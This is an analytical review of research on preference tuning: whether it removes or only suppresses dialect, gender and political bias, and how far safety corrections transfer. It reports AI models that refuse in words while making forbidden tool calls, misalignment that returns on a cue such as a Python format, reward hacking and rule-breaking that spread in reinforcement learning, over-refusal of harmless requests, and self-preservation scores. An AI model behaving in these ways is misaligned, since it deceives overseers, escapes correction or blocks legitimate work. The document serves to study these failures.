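Barnhart and colleagues did the tuning themselves, which allows a cleaner comparison. They trained Llama 3 8B on the HH data with DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO favours the chosen response over the rejected one without a reference model. RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that, like GRPO, scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Further DPO runs used Mistral 7B as the base model, three passes through the data instead of one, two other preference datasets, and 74,806 HH examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE.

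When each trait's association score is plotted against how favourable people consider the trait, an unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero. Llama 3 8B produced a U-shaped curve before tuning, because it linked both very good and very bad traits with AAE and neutral ones with SAE. The curve kept roughly this shape after every tuning method. Mistral started with a different curve, and DPO hardly changed it.

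DPO raised Llama's association scores by 0.175 on average, which makes a trait about 19% more likely after an AAE tweet relative to its SAE version. When SFT came first, the average rise was only 0.053. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" biases and makes them harder to change. But the average covers both good and bad traits, so a larger shift isn't necessarily an improvement. The HH data also contained little that would teach either model to judge AAE speakers differently, so a small change is as much evidence of that gap in the data as of resistance to training.

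Associations with named racial groups changed more, but these measurements are noisy because only a few words name such groups. The results also differ from those of Hofmann and colleagues. In Barnhart and colleagues' tests, the top traits for African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model, even when the prompt named the group.

Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's tuned version, had perhaps the flattest curve, but it lay entirely below zero, so the model linked most traits with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias. It could also mean that trait words of every kind had become less likely to follow an AAE tweet, which would be fairly harmless.

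Barnhart and colleagues tested only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of their datasets targeted dialect bias. Even the translated examples only exposed the model to AAE and didn't compare fair and unfair judgements of its speakers. The experiments show that general preference data does little about dialect bias, but not what targeted data would do.

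Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce dialect bias through training, though not with preference pairs, and had mixed results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, they had Llama 3.1 8B rate tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They then trained it to give the African American English version of each tweet the scores it had given the Standard American English version. When the model rated one tweet at a time, the difference between the dialects shrank for about half the traits and grew for several others. When it rated both versions side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, so the details are uncertain.

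Kondapally and colleagues' tests of models without this extra training complicate the contrast between direct and indirect bias. Rating the tweets side by side increased the bias in all three main models, and stating each tweet's dialect in the prompt increased it further in two of them, including DeepSeek-V3. When the models rated tweets separately, however, the dialect labels made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because labelling a tweet's dialect isn't the same as asking about African Americans, but they show that mentioning a sensitive attribute doesn't reliably make a tuned model fairer.

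### Gender identity and the role of SFT

A bias in a finished model may come from the base model, but later training can also add it. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) examined both possibilities for bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They tested two Pythia and two Llama models, each in four versions. The tuning data came from HH and two other public preference datasets.

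The prompts introduced a person, as in "Alex is genderfluid and", and the model continued the text. A classifier then judged whether the continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how much more often this happened for gender-diverse people than for people with a binary gender, in percentage points:

| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
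| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models but widened it in Llama 13B. Ovalle and colleagues also report a significant decrease for Llama 7B, although its confidence intervals before and after DPO overlap almost completely. SFT followed by DPO widened the gap in three of the four models.

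These figures fit the idea that training introduces bias at least as well as they fit the paper's title, which suggests that tuned models inherit their bias from base models. The gaps in the base models ranged from 3.9 to 14.7 points, yet after SFT and DPO all four gaps were between 13 and 16. Llama 13B had the smallest initial gap, and SFT alone more than tripled it, so training seems to have introduced most of the bias in that model.

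The preference data may explain this. Ovalle and colleagues found 1,043 examples with relevant terms in a dataset of Reddit discussions, 250 in HH and 12 in the third dataset. Some of the Reddit examples were arguments about contentious topics such as transgender athletes, and SFT on the chosen responses would teach a model to imitate them. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the data.

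The classifier doesn't distinguish prejudiced portrayals from other negative ones. After DPO, Llama 13B continued one description of a bigender person by saying that she was living a lie and feared her bosses would fire her. The first part is an insult, but the second describes discrimination that a sympathetic writer might also mention.

Ovalle and colleagues also compared stigmatising sentences about gender-diverse people, such as a claim that they are unfit for professional work, with the same sentences about a binary gender group. They used the DPO score, which measures how much training raised or lowered a sentence's probability. In seven of the eight models trained with DPO, the sentence about gender-diverse people scored higher in 58–92% of pairs, where 50% would be neutral. The comparison included no favourable sentences, so the result could also occur if training made all mentions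 of gender-diverse people more likely.

If this preference came mainly from the reference model, the reference model's own preferences should predict it. But the correlation between the two was at most 0.21 in the Llama models and close to zero or negative in the Pythia models, so the reference model explains only a small part of the result.

### Do indirect questions reveal more bias?

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader claim about suppressed bias. All six authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps in developers' safety training. But the paper reports enough figures for readers to check its conclusions, and the figures don't support all of them.

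The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2, for nine types of bias, such as caste, race, gender and accent. They arranged seven tasks from explicit to implicit. In one explicit task, the model chooses which of two people from different groups should receive a role or privilege, such as a seat with the village elders. In an implicit task, it matches a description, such as "pure and sacred", to a caste. The *stereotype score* is the share of answered prompts on which the model makes the stereotypical choice, where 0.5 is neutral.

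Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones, but several of their results show the opposite pattern. The average score was 0.98 on the explicit decision task and 0.815 on sentence completion, which they class as implicit. Four of the seven models had a higher average on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones. The difference is large for the paper's main example, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 1.00 on decisions and 0.574 on sentence completion.

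Scores also varied greatly within each category. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.910 and 0.156 on the two explicit tasks and between 0.149 and 0.989 on the implicit ones. Some other feature of the tasks evidently matters more than how openly they test for bias.

Kumar and colleagues explain this result by arguing that safety training works through refusals, which the score excludes. On average, the models refused 16.1% of decision prompts and 9.7% of sentence completions. If we count refusals as non-stereotypical answers, the published counts give scores of about 0.62 for decisions and 0.67 for sentence completion. This is the order the researchers expected, but the difference is small.

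A problem remains even after this correction, because the models gave usable answers to only 28% of the decision prompts, and more than half produced neither an answer nor a refusal. The score also excludes off-topic responses and repetitions of the prompt, but recent models are unlikely to produce so many of them. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 1.00 is based on 136 answers to 2,478 prompts.

The wording of some implicit prompts strongly encourages a stereotyped answer. In one task, the model must assign people to roles "based on common societal perceptions", which makes the stereotypical answer the correct one. In the fill-in-the-blank task, it must pick the most logical choice from a list of groups. All seven models scored about 0.99 on that task, which may reflect knowledge of the stereotypes more than a tendency to apply them.

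Kumar and colleagues also argue that developers put less effort into biases that researchers have studied less. They use the number of published benchmarks as a proxy for that effort. Caste, with one benchmark, had an average score of 0.727, while race, with seven, had 0.606. Every model scored higher on average on the less-studied biases. But GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on gender, which has eight benchmarks, than on four of the six less-studied biases, which contradicts the claim that no model inverts the ranking. More importantly, we can't infer what a company put in its training data from the number of public benchmarks.

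The comparison of refusals within a single task is more convincing. On fill-in-the-blank prompts about caste, the models refused 8.7% of those with insulting descriptions and 1.0% of those with flattering ones. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Training that targets insults would plausibly produce this pattern, because praise for a privileged group looks harmless to a rater who sees one answer at a time. But Kumar and colleagues tested only finished models, not earlier checkpoints, so they can't tell whether training redirected a bias, reduced it or had no effect.

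### Looking for the bias inside the model

Several researchers have looked inside models for a more direct answer. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, first asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B whether "black" was related to words for weapons, guilt or unpleasant things. Biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned model. When the models instead had to pair "black" and "white" with such words, the rate at which "black" got the negative word rose from 64.1% in the base model to 91.4% in the tuned model. Random pairing would give 50%.

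The tuned model seems to have treated the two words as colours. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. When they specified in the prompt that the words were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test.

Sun and colleagues then copied the 8B version's internal activations for "black" and "white" into a prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the tuned model moved the answer towards colour, while those from the base model did not strongly favour either answer. When they replaced the activations in the pairing task with ones from a prompt about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They conclude that the safety training takes effect only when the model represents the words as racial.

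This is better evidence of a mechanism than a difference in test scores, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. But if the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with an unpleasant word doesn't necessarily express a racial stereotype. Sun and colleagues count it as bias because a reader could plausibly interpret it as a stereotype. The tuned 8B model also gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, so it lacked the fair direct answers that made the 70B model's behaviour puzzling.

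Tam, in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for political rather than racial content. Tam used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents a text as 4,096 numbers. Tam fitted the probe to the tuned model's activations at layer 18 for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The resulting partisan score is

$$s = h\cdot\hat\omega$$

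where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat\omega$ contains a weight for each of them. Given one tweet from each party, the probe gives the Republican one the higher score about 93.5% of the time.

Tam ran 84 unfinished sentences, most of them on political topics, through the base and tuned models. Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the tuned model. The tuned model's text was also more neutral. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the tuned model described the organisation and listed its positions.

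The narrower range suggests a weaker partisan signal, but Tam fitted the probe to the tuned model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. Other differences could also narrow the range. For example, if only the tuned model received its prompts in chat format, they would all have ended with the same tokens. Fitting a second probe to the base model would help, as would checking whether scores along random directions narrow just as much.

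The probe also picks up style. The tuned model's scores centred on 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Tam attributes most of this offset to the baseline for the analysis, the average congressional tweet. A smaller part came from a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in Republican tweets.

Tam used a *sparse autoencoder* to find such features. It approximates each set of activations by combining 64 entries from a learned dictionary of 32,768 features. Tam read the tweets that most informative features were activated by and identified five features with clear political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. None of the five was active in the tuned model on any of the 84 prompts, but they were seldom active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and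 another feature was active on six prompts, including ones about breakfast and buying a car. A drop from a few activations to none is weak evidence that tuning switched off political content.

Tam next *steered* the models by adding a feature's direction to the activations as they generated text. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning cut the causal path from partisan representations to the text. The partisan score necessarily moved by the same amount in both models, because adding a fixed vector to $h$ always changes $h\cdot\hat\omega$ equally.

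Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, had already steered the same tuned model along the full probe direction and changed what it wrote, so "cut" is too strong. Steering left made it write that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive coverage, while steering right made it call the policy a nightmare for taxpayers. The steering wasn't precise, since steering right on the repeal of Obamacare produced arguments against repeal.

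The size of the intervention may explain why one experiment worked and the other didn't. At the highest strength in *The Neutral Mask*, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12. The prompt format may also matter, because in the examples from *The Amplifying Mirror*, the tuned model continued sentences much as a base model would, instead of replying as an assistant.

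Both papers study the same small model. Its tuning combined SFT and DPO, so Tam's comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The balanced answers came from open-ended prompts, not forced-choice political tests. More fundamentally, a probe detects information whether or not the model uses it in its answers. A model needs some representation of how the parties differ to explain a debate in Congress, so finding one in a neutral model isn't evidence of a hidden bias.

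### What "suppressed, not removed" would have to mean

In its weakest sense, the phrase means that a bias has gone from the answers to some prompts but remains in the answers to others. Hofmann and colleagues' results support this claim, which doesn't require anything to be hidden. If the rewards don't depend on how a model judges speakers of African American English, even ideal RLHF can leave its old judgements in place. It would be clearer to say that the training didn't cover those judgements.

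The stronger claim is that the model still has a mechanism that would produce biased answers to the direct question, and that tuning added something that blocks it. If this is correct, interfering with the block should bring back the base model's particular biases at roughly their original rate. Biased text alone wouldn't confirm the claim, because a large change to the activations might create a bias that the base model never had.

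A control model would help separate these possibilities. Suppose an intervention raised the share of biased direct answers in the tuned Llama 3 70B from 8% back to about 50%, the base model's rate. If the same intervention had little effect on a similar model that never had the bias, that would be good evidence that the tuned model's bias had been suppressed. If it raised both models to 50%, the intervention itself would probably be the cause.

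Researchers could also test for a suppressed bias by fine-tuning both models on a few biased examples and measuring how quickly the bias appears on new questions. A suppressed bias should return faster in the preference-tuned model than it develops in the control. The number of examples would need a limit, because enough training can teach almost any model a bias.

The control is the most expensive part to build because it requires training a model from scratch on text that doesn't teach the bias. Small models and an invented stereotype would be enough for a first attempt. Researchers could add the stereotype to one model's training text, leave it out of the other's, and then give both the same preference tuning.

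## How far a correction spreads beyond the training examples

Tuning can make a model's direct answers fairer without removing its dialect bias, so a correction doesn't automatically spread to every setting where a behaviour occurs. The formula for ideal RLHF can't predict how far a correction will spread, because it treats each prompt separately.

There is good experimental evidence for two views of how far a correction spreads. One is that training corrects roughly the cases it samples, so a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests in conversation would need further training to refuse them when it can use tools. The other is that training shapes broad traits, such as honesty or caution, which affect the model's behaviour everywhere, so a fairly small set of well-chosen examples could improve a model in settings its developers never considered.

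### Refusals in text and in tool calls

Some of the best evidence for narrow transfer comes from models that can call tools as well as write replies. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, in six fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each model had simulated tools, such as a patient-record search, and received requests for data it should not access. The system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. A program compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions and searched the model's final message for a refusal.

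All six models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call. The rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With the safety prompt, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek, and there were still 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal details in its answer while putting the real details into a tool call.

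Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the final message comes after the last tool call. A model might look up the data, identify it as confidential and then decline to pass it on. That is still a failure, since a real query would already have gone through, but the model hasn't acted against an earlier refusal.

Differences between the models also partly reflect how readily they use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models, but it called no tools in 74% of its runs. Across all the models, only 11–24% of runs with at least one call had no forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. This seems a little harsh, because making no call is usually the right response to a harmful request. In four of the six fields, the test also counted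 any use of a data tool as forbidden.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate decision processes, and that safety training has mainly affected text because that is what raters judge. The two processes can't be entirely separate, though, because adding three sentences about safety to the system prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden tool call from 31% to 73%.

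Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared the same requests with and without tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions. One was an ordinary chat message, one came with tools, and one added pressure of the kind found in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered all of them, and 20 fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls. The table shows the results for tools without the added pressure:

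| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those requests | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the overall rates that Gupta and colleagues report. Every model made unsafe tool calls less often on requests it had refused in chat, so a chat refusal partly predicts tool use. Llama's rate was about half as high on those requests, but Qwen's was only slightly lower. Command R's rates are low mostly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

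Added pressure raised the rate on refused requests from 52% to 66% in Qwen, but hardly changed it in three of the other models. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the rate in all five models, though by very different proportions, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

The tool and chat versions differ in wording as well as in access to tools, because only the tool prompts name specific tools. A model may refuse one wording of a request and accept another even in ordinary chat. Comparing two chat wordings of each request would show how much of the gap comes from this inconsistency.

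### What the internal measurements explain

Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. To find this direction, they took the average activations just before the model's answer to harmful chat prompts, $\mu_{\text{harm}}$, and to harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{benign}}$, and computed

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}\rVert}$$

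The *refusal activation* of a prompt is how far the model's activations on that prompt point along $\hat r$. Refusal activation fell in four of the five models when tools were available. It also helped predict unsafe calls in all five. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with one without, the unsafe run had the lower refusal activation 76–86% of the time.

The researchers then reset the refusal activation in tool runs to its value for the matching chat prompt. This prevented between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, which made few to begin with. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools. When it still made a call, the call was unsafe at least 80% of the time.

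A weaker refusal signal explains only part of the gap. Llama made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, yet its refusal activation didn't fall significantly. Command R's refusal activation fell most clearly, but its gap was the smallest. It is also doubtful that $\hat r$ represents refusal in every model. Removing $\hat r$ from Command R cut refusals of harmful chat requests from 68% to 33%, as expected, but removing it from Qwen raised refusals from 78% to 94%.

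Both studies tested only finished models, so they can't show that a lack of tool-use examples in training caused the gap. It is a plausible cause, since Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, for example, seems to contain no tool-use prompts.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then giving them tools and new harmful requests. The rate of harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The same training didn't give clear results in some other models, and each result comes from a single training run. Refusals seem able to spread from text to tool calls, but developers can't rely on this happening.

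### Harmful behaviour that returns with a cue

Narrow training can also have broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful advice and express extreme views on unrelated topics, a pattern they called *emergent misalignment*. Two proposed remedies are to mix harmless conversations into the harmful data and to train on them afterwards. Both resemble developers' practice of adding ordinary chat data to a training run.

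Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested these remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The harmless data combined prompts from the helpfulness part of the HH dataset with answers by GPT-4.1. After training, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the questions once in the normal way and once with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. The second version resembles the insecure-code data in form, but it doesn't ask for anything harmful. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned when the training data was a mixture:

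| Model | Normal questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the normal questions would have seen almost no problem, even in a model trained mostly on insecure code. With the Python format, some misalignment appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

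The reason may be that the model learns from the mixture when to misbehave. All the harmful examples involve code and all the harmless ones are conversations, so a model can fit both by behaving badly only when a prompt looks like a coding task. The harmless examples don't discourage bad behaviour on those prompts.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient. It then gave no misaligned answers to the normal questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The bad behaviour had spread well beyond recipes, but only to conversations about fish or the sea.

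Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the normal questions. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly ten answers across three training runs. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the later training didn't completely remove the behaviour, but it removed most of it even in the Python format, which the harmless examples didn't include. This result supports broad transfer at least as much as narrow transfer.

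These experiments used only SFT. Reinforcement learning might have different effects because it uses the model's own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they then asked the eight open questions with the same system prompt, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. With similar or opposite system prompts, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. When they repeated the experiment with two other models, training on the model's own answers reduced misalignment in only one of them.

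The closest evidence on preference tuning comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) started with models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally. They then applied RLHF with chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. This resembles the divide between text refusals and tool calls, but here the researchers compared the models before and after RLHF.

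### Rewarding general traits

The strongest case for broad transfer comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The conversations covered twelve fields, from health to engineering, and each conversation had its own rubric. In one example, a user can't find a study of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier. The rubric rewards the assistant for withdrawing the claim and not inventing another source.

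The reward came from rubrics rather than human comparisons, so the experiment tests a method closely related to preference tuning, not preference tuning itself. The researchers replaced 5% of the data in a normal reinforcement-learning run with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on normal data alone.

The model trained on traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built for other purposes. These covered deception, health advice and cheating on coding tasks, among other things. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, while scores on three evaluations got significantly worse. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. On the researchers' own test of the trained traits, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.61.

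Some of the 53 evaluations measure behaviours that the training conversations also cover, though in a different form. Training a model not to invent medical sources, for example, is relevant to a deception test. For a harder comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with one significant decline. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, for example, rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

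Another control used the original conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. The resulting model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The conversations made little difference unless the reward separated good responses from bad ones on those traits. This fits the idea of coverage, but also shows that the rewarded feature can be as general as honesty.

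The improvement was broad, but smaller and less even than the main figures suggest. Some of it came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at prompts that neither model refused and found an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 20 tests. The gain averaged 0.20 on the seven tests of traits that the training had targeted and about 0.06 on the other 13, with almost no gain on scheming, deception in the model's reasoning or compliance with OpenAI's guidelines.

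The gains were also smaller on more realistic prompts. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's models, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have become better at recognising tests, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, or the real prompts may have left less room for improvement.

Even a large gain can leave a serious problem in one setting. In a test of deception during tool use, which the training didn't target, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. This result could be cited as evidence of either broad or narrow transfer, because the rate fell by 23.5 points but misaligned behaviour still occurred in about two-thirds of cases.

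The same disagreement could arise over the results when the researchers deliberately trained models to give bad medical advice. A general misalignment score fell by 0.36 in a model that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the model trained on traits. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the scores fell by 0.35 and 0.31. The trait training seems to have limited how far the bad behaviour spread beyond medicine, but to have given little protection within it. However, only the trait-trained model had received any reinforcement learning, so the trait rewards may not be responsible for the difference.

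Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a model on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat, applying the trait rewards, and then asking the open questions with and without the Python format. If the trait rewards reduced misalignment with the Python format as much as they improved behaviour without it, that would be strong evidence for a general trait.

Harmful behaviour can spread in reinforcement learning too. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used tasks that could always be completed within the rules, but where breaking a rule could earn a higher reward. Rule-breaking became frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and it carried over to new tasks. Respect for the rules, when rewarded, also carried over to new tasks and to different wordings of the permissions, so broad transfer is an advantage only if the reward is right.

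### Sixty-six statements about personality

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tried to reduce harmful answers without using any harmful requests in training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 66 statements about personality, teaching it to agree with 45, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 about flattery, malice and making things up. They used *latent adversarial training*, which alters the model's internal activations during training to push it towards the wrong response, so the model has to learn to give the right one anyway. The experiment is an unusually clear test of whether a general trait can affect specific behaviour, although the method isn't preference tuning.

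Across six sets of harmful requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The researchers also trained a version to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. This version was more vulnerable than the original model to most of the attacks. For instance, one automated jailbreak method succeeded against it 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original. The content of the statements therefore mattered as well as the training method.

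The model may have learned something cruder than good character. It refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement on an earlier method, which refused 99.6%, but at either rate the model could hardly tell a harmful request from one that merely resembles it. It still answered 99% of ordinary requests, so it had not become generally unhelpful. The training probably strengthened a tendency to refuse anything suspicious, which Llama 3 8B Instruct already had from its earlier safety training. A similar experiment on a base model would show whether the statements can create such a tendency.

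### Do alignment scores rise and fall together?

If training shapes broad traits, a model that does well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Two groups have measured this across finished models, with very different results:

| | Jagadeesh and colleagues | *Pressure Reveals Character* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, all from OpenAI | 24, from nine developers |
| Tests | 33 evaluations from many sources | 37 behaviours in one benchmark |
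| Average correlation between tests | 0.107 | 0.540 |
| Variation explained by the first component | 28.2% | 60.2% |

The first component is the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. In the OpenAI data, the average correlation and the share of variation explained by the first component are both higher than chance would produce. When Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, the average correlation stayed between about −0.02 and 0.03, and the first component explained at most about 21% of the variation. The test scores are therefore related, but one score doesn't predict another well.

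Petrova and Burden (2026) found a much stronger pattern in *Pressure Reveals Character*, where about 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. They compare the first component to the general factor in human intelligence tests. They used 904 scenarios, many with several turns, in which good behaviour has a downside. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have experience at a startup accelerator, and the model has to maintain its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every response from 1 to 5.

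The choice of models alone could produce most of the difference. Suppose a model's score on test $k$ is $s_k = g + e_k$, where $g$ is its general level of alignment and $e_k$ is specific to that test. If the specific parts are independent and vary equally, the correlation between any two tests is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

A correlation of 0.54 requires the variance of $g$ to be 1.17 times that of $e$, while a correlation of 0.107 requires it to be only 0.12 times. The same tests could therefore give both results if the standard deviation of the general level among OpenAI's models were about a third of that among the models from nine developers. This is quite plausible, since Petrova and Burden's models had average scores from 2.92 to 4.66, and models from a single company probably share much of their safety training.

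Differences between the tests would also make their results differ. Petrova and Burden's scenarios share a format and a judge, so if the judge gives higher scores to one model's cautious style, all 37 of that model's scores may rise. They found little sign that Claude scored other Claude models higher, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards a certain style. OpenAI's 33 evaluations came from different teams and used different formats and graders, so they have fewer shared quirks that could raise the correlations. Even two tests of cheating, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, didn't correlate strongly.

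General capability is another shared influence. In Petrova and Burden's data, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with a standard index of model capabilities. If capability affects each behaviour only through the general factor, removing capability's effect would lower the average correlation from 0.54 to roughly 0.36. Jagadeesh and colleagues removed this effect directly in the OpenAI data, and the average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063. Running both sets of tests on the same models would show how much of the remaining difference between the two averages comes from the tests.

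Neither result is strong evidence of how far training spreads. A developer that works hard to reduce flattery probably also works hard to protect privacy, using separate data for each, which would produce a correlation without any transfer. Petrova and Burden mention this possibility. A low correlation doesn't rule out transfer either. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait training improved scores on most of their evaluations, even though scores on such evaluations are only weakly related across OpenAI's models.

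Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours that didn't fit the general factor, and its loading of −0.113 is too small to show a relationship in either direction. With 24 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 in size to be statistically significant, and the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and any other behaviour was −0.26. Self-preservation may be unrelated to the rest, in which case a good overall score gives no information about it. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a high score on their scale stands for good behaviour, so a negative loading would mean that models with better overall scores did slightly worse on self-preservation.

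## How to test for uneven coverage

To test whether a behaviour improved because the preference data covered it, researchers can score how strongly the comparisons in the data discourage each behaviour, then measure how much each behaviour changed between checkpoints. This test is more direct than looking at correlations between finished models, which can't show whether coverage caused the improvement. Scoring comes first because people who already know that flattery persisted can usually find a reason why the data didn't cover it.

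### Scoring coverage from the data

The score comes from a random sample of $N$ preference pairs. People or a language model label every response for every behaviour, without knowing which response the rater chose. Let $n_C$ be the number of pairs in which only the chosen response shows the behaviour, and $n_R$ the number in which only the rejected response does. The *coverage score* is

$$C = \frac{n_C - n_R}{N}$$

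This is the behaviour's rate among chosen responses minus its rate among rejected ones. A score well below zero means that the comparisons discourage the behaviour. The following table uses invented counts for three unwanted behaviours in 10,000 pairs:

| Behaviour | Only the chosen response shows it | Only the rejected response shows it | Coverage score | $\log(n_C/n_R)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 200 | 1,800 | −16% | −2.20 |
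| Untargeted | 1,100 | 1,200 | −1% | −0.09 |
| Rare | 5 | 45 | −0.4% | −2.20 |

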